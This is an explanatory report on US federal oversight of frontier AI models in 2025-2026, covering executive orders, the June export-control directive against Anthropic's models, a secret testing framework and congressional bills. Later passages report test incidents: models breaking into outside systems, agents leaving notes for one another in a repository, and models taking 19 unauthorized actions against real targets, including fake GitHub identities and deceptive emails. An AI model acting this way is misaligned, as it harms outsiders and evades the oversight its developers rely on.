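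Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, goes further in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), arguing that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

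The text supports the first description better than the word "removing" in EPIC's title. NSPM-11 calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and orders standard methods for testing it. It also gave officials 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to write a policy on AI in national security systems that was as consistent as appropriate with the rules for other agencies, such as M-25-21. Practices that began in Biden's M-24-10 could therefore reach military and intelligence systems through a Trump memorandum. EPIC's concern is still reasonable, because "appropriate" gives officials a lot of discretion and part of the new policy is in a classified annex.

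NSPM-11 also did not fill the role AISI had held. Trump did not address it to the Secretary of Commerce, and it does not mention CAISI. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) notes that he had dealt with the testing of frontier models three days earlier, in a separate order that set up a voluntary framework for assessing their cyber capabilities.

### A clean break or continuity?

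Brookings made the main case for continuity in May 2025, writing that OMB had "chosen not to dismantle" the structure it inherited. Brookings expected the action plan, then two months away, to reflect the same priorities.

Federal law requires both the guidance and the inventories, so part of that continuity was not really a choice. Trump had also set out principles for trustworthy federal AI in an executive order of December 2020, which both new memoranda cite. Vought's decision to keep the chief AI officers is better evidence of deliberate continuity, because M-25-21 bases those posts on Trump's own executive orders and cites no statute that requires them. He also kept a detailed list of minimum practices.

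But Brookings was comparing rules for the government's own use of AI, which changed the least. Even so, the new rules dropped the duties to test for demographic disparities and to notify people of adverse decisions. Policy changed much more for private developers. Neither the memoranda nor the action plan restored the reporting requirement, and CAISI's evaluations depended on the companies' cooperation.

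## How did the government learn about frontier models once compulsory reporting ended?

After the Biden order's reporting requirement lapsed in January 2025, AI developers had no general federal duty to tell the government about their frontier models, the most capable of the day. Testing continued under the 2024 agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed with the institute now called CAISI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these agreements gave the government access to each company's major new models before and after public release. They did not provide for public transparency about the tests, and they did not cover other frontier developers. Early in 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with frontier labs for testing through CAISI before release (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*,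 2026), though no law required developers to sign them.

Some states went further by passing their own reporting laws. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to a state office. Its law uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the Biden order. New York passed a similar law that will require incident reports within 72 hours from January 2027. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order cannot itself repeal those laws.

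### Mythos and the cancelled signing

The White House took up the issue again in the spring of 2026 because of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Business Today (2026) reported that the model could find zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's maker) on its own in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing. At the end of April, OpenAI announced a similarly restricted release of its cybersecurity model.

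Trump's officials then drafted an order on AI and cybersecurity. On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing the next afternoon. It called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of" the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

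David Sacks, who had by then left his post as White House AI adviser, had called Trump that morning. He reportedly told him that some in the industry feared a voluntary review could become a licensing system in practice. Days earlier, Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and more than 60 allied figures had urged Trump to make testing of advanced models mandatory.

The leaked draft set a 90-day review window. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that developers had recently released six models within three months. If each had gone through a full review, the government could have been reviewing all six at once. Frazier and Rozenshtein accepted that delay was a real drawback but still favoured the order, because they expected that a White House without a settled procedure would improvise under pressure and overreach. They published that warning on 26 May, 17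 days before the government forced two of Anthropic's models offline.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

Trump signed a revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that it cut the review window from 90 days to 30. Most of the order is about defending government networks, but section 3 covers frontier models. It gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to build two things.

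One source of information is a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests of what a model can do in cyberattack and defence. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate".

The other is a voluntary framework that lets developers do three things. A developer can ask whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", who may get it well before the public does. The developer and the government can also choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

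Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. The draft that Trump refused to sign in May contained the same clause.

Christopher Koopman, the Abundance Institute's chief executive, objected that only part of the scheme was optional. In a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), he argued that a developer can refuse access but not the label, which the NSA assigns through a benchmark "you can't see or contest". The order's text supports his point about the label, since the NSA can designate a model without the developer's consent. But the order attaches no duty to the label, so the practical risk is that customers or other agencies might treat a covered model differently.

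### The June restrictions

On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used a compulsory power. It sent Anthropic a directive covering two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the second of which Anthropic had released widely with strong limits on cybersecurity tasks. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the directive required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

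The government acted on a reported "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Amazon had raised the concern, and the administration believed that Anthropic had not responded seriously. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes that the finding was serious. The company wrote that the government's letter gave no details, that officials had described the problem only verbally, and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It also wrote that other public models could find the same minor vulnerabilities without any bypass. Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe releases, but wanted Congress to set a transparent process for using it.

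Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the directive as an "is-informed" letter, with which his department privately tells a company that it needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the department often sends such letters about chip exports to particular Chinese customers, but had never sent one this broad. The letter cited two legal grounds:

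- section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security;
- section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets BIS require a licence where goods might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown considers both uses new. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give BIS the power over remote access that the letter already relied on. The military intelligence regulation applies to particular countries, while the letter covered foreigners everywhere. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

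EO 14409's ban on mandatory licensing limits only what officials may do under section 3 of that order, so it was no obstacle. Another clause preserves agencies' existing statutory powers.

Lutnick relaxed the controls on 26 June, but only on Mythos 5 and only for approved organisations. He lifted them for both models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to the government, according to a letter seen by Reuters and described in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments. The Commerce Department had thus obtained a promise to report from a single company, seventeen months after Trump ended compulsory reporting for the whole industry.

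OpenAI's case was milder. On 26 June it launched GPT-5.6 Sol, its new flagship, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), officials had seen the model's capabilities in advance and asked for the limit. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. OpenAI also wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default". A request is easier to refuse than a directive, but OpenAI agreed to this one two weeks after a competitor lost its two best models overnight.

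### A framework that the public cannot read

The White House finished the voluntary framework on time but did not publish it. One official told Axios that officials would not necessarily broadcast something just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). On 4 August officials presented the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it.

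The known details of the framework come from people familiar with the talks. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, without clearly defining either condition. Developers are to submit models that are nearly ready for launch, and officials from several agencies review them. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, and even the developer's staff have limited access to it.

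Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to fall outside the framework. Nolan observes that this leaves out the Chinese releases that most worry U.S. officials. The government can test models that are already public without anyone's permission, so the omission matters more for American open-weight models that have not yet been released, because their developers cannot withdraw the weights once they are out.

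Groups that otherwise disagree criticized the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules, argued that a rulebook for public safety does not work if only the companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expected a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than Biden's policy. In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the participating companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The text was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked which models it covered in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. No public version is known to have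 appeared by early December.

### The accord of 29 September

Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during testing. Anthropic reported four cases. OpenAI's researchers traced a breach of the AI company Hugging Face to early May, when agents working on tests of an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository.

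Trump responded with another voluntary measure. On 29 September he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that it asks of companies training and deploying frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended hacking;
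- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The information in this scheme goes to the board, and none of the four layers includes a report to the government. The accord also creates no legal duties, though it leaves open the possibility that laws will eventually follow. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police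 AI safety but named no members.

On the same day, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage. The order gave officials no new information about any model, though the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents it as the start of a new era.

### Proposals in Congress

Only Congress can settle whether developers must report or submit to tests. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Such a law would go well beyond section 4.2 of the Biden order, which did not let the government stop a release. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were meanwhile pressing for a vote on their own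 AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

Lawmakers also disagree about who should do the testing. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency in charge instead of the "national security apparatus". Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes legislative principles from the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. None of these proposals had become law by early December, when members were discussing plans for the Congress that convenes in January 2027, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

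### Compulsory reports and voluntary access compared

| | Section 4.2(a) of the Biden order | Section 3 of EO 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training compute (above 10^26 operations for most models) | Cyber capability on a classified benchmark |
| Compulsion | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Risks covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; evasion of human control | Cyberattacks |
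| What the government gets | Written information on training, security and red-team results | Access to the model itself |
| Timing | Ongoing, from planned training onwards | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| Receiving agency | Commerce Department | No single agency named; NSA decides which models are covered |

Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, and executives quoted by Politico have argued that ending the reports left the government unprepared. The events of June partly support this argument. The Biden order named cyberattacks among the dangers, and its reporting threshold would almost certainly have covered a flagship model of 2026, since Grok-3 had passed it by early 2025. By the time Mythos appeared, Commerce Department staff could have had two years of practice reading companies' red-team results.

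The government already knew something about the models it restricted in June. Anthropic states that American officials had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. The warning that mattered came from Amazon and concerned a jailbreak technique that those tests had apparently missed. A company cannot report a jailbreak before anyone has found it. Officials lacked an agreed way to judge the warning and a measured response to it, neither of which the Biden order had supplied.

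Defenders of the revocation can also fairly object that the reporting requirement rested on a disputed reading of the Defense Production Act. But this is a weak defence of what replaced it, because the June directive relied on readings of export law that were at least as new. The directive also cut off every user of two commercial products, whereas the Biden order had required companies to answer questions.

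The objection to compute thresholds has become stronger since 2024. OpenAI found that all three GPT-5.6 models, including the small and cheap Luna, improved strongly at cyber tasks when given more time to reason. That extra computing happens when someone uses the model, so a threshold based on training compute does not count it. A direct test of cyber skill can identify a small but dangerous model if the developer submits it. However, the NSA's benchmark would not flag a model that was mediocre at hacking but unusually good at helping someone make a biological weapon.

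The best argument for giving governments access to models, rather than just written reports, comes from Britain. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. Nolan reports that in July the institute gave Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol internet access, with key cyber safeguards switched off, and recorded 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organisations. They included fake identities on the software site GitHub and deceptive emails. The institute attributed the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours, but its researchers do not fully understand why the models turned to real targets. A written summary of the developers' own tests might never have mentioned such behaviour.

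Access to models also leaves gaps. The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme will miss models if major developers decline to take part or if officials define covered models too narrowly, and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks. Outsiders cannot tell how large these gaps are because the participants are unnamed and the criteria are secret. They also cannot compare the scheme with the old reports, which remain confidential. Officials learn little from a month with a nearly finished model about which training runs a company is planning, who holds the weights or where the large computing clusters are. Access and compulsory reporting can coexist, as they did in the last months of Biden's term.
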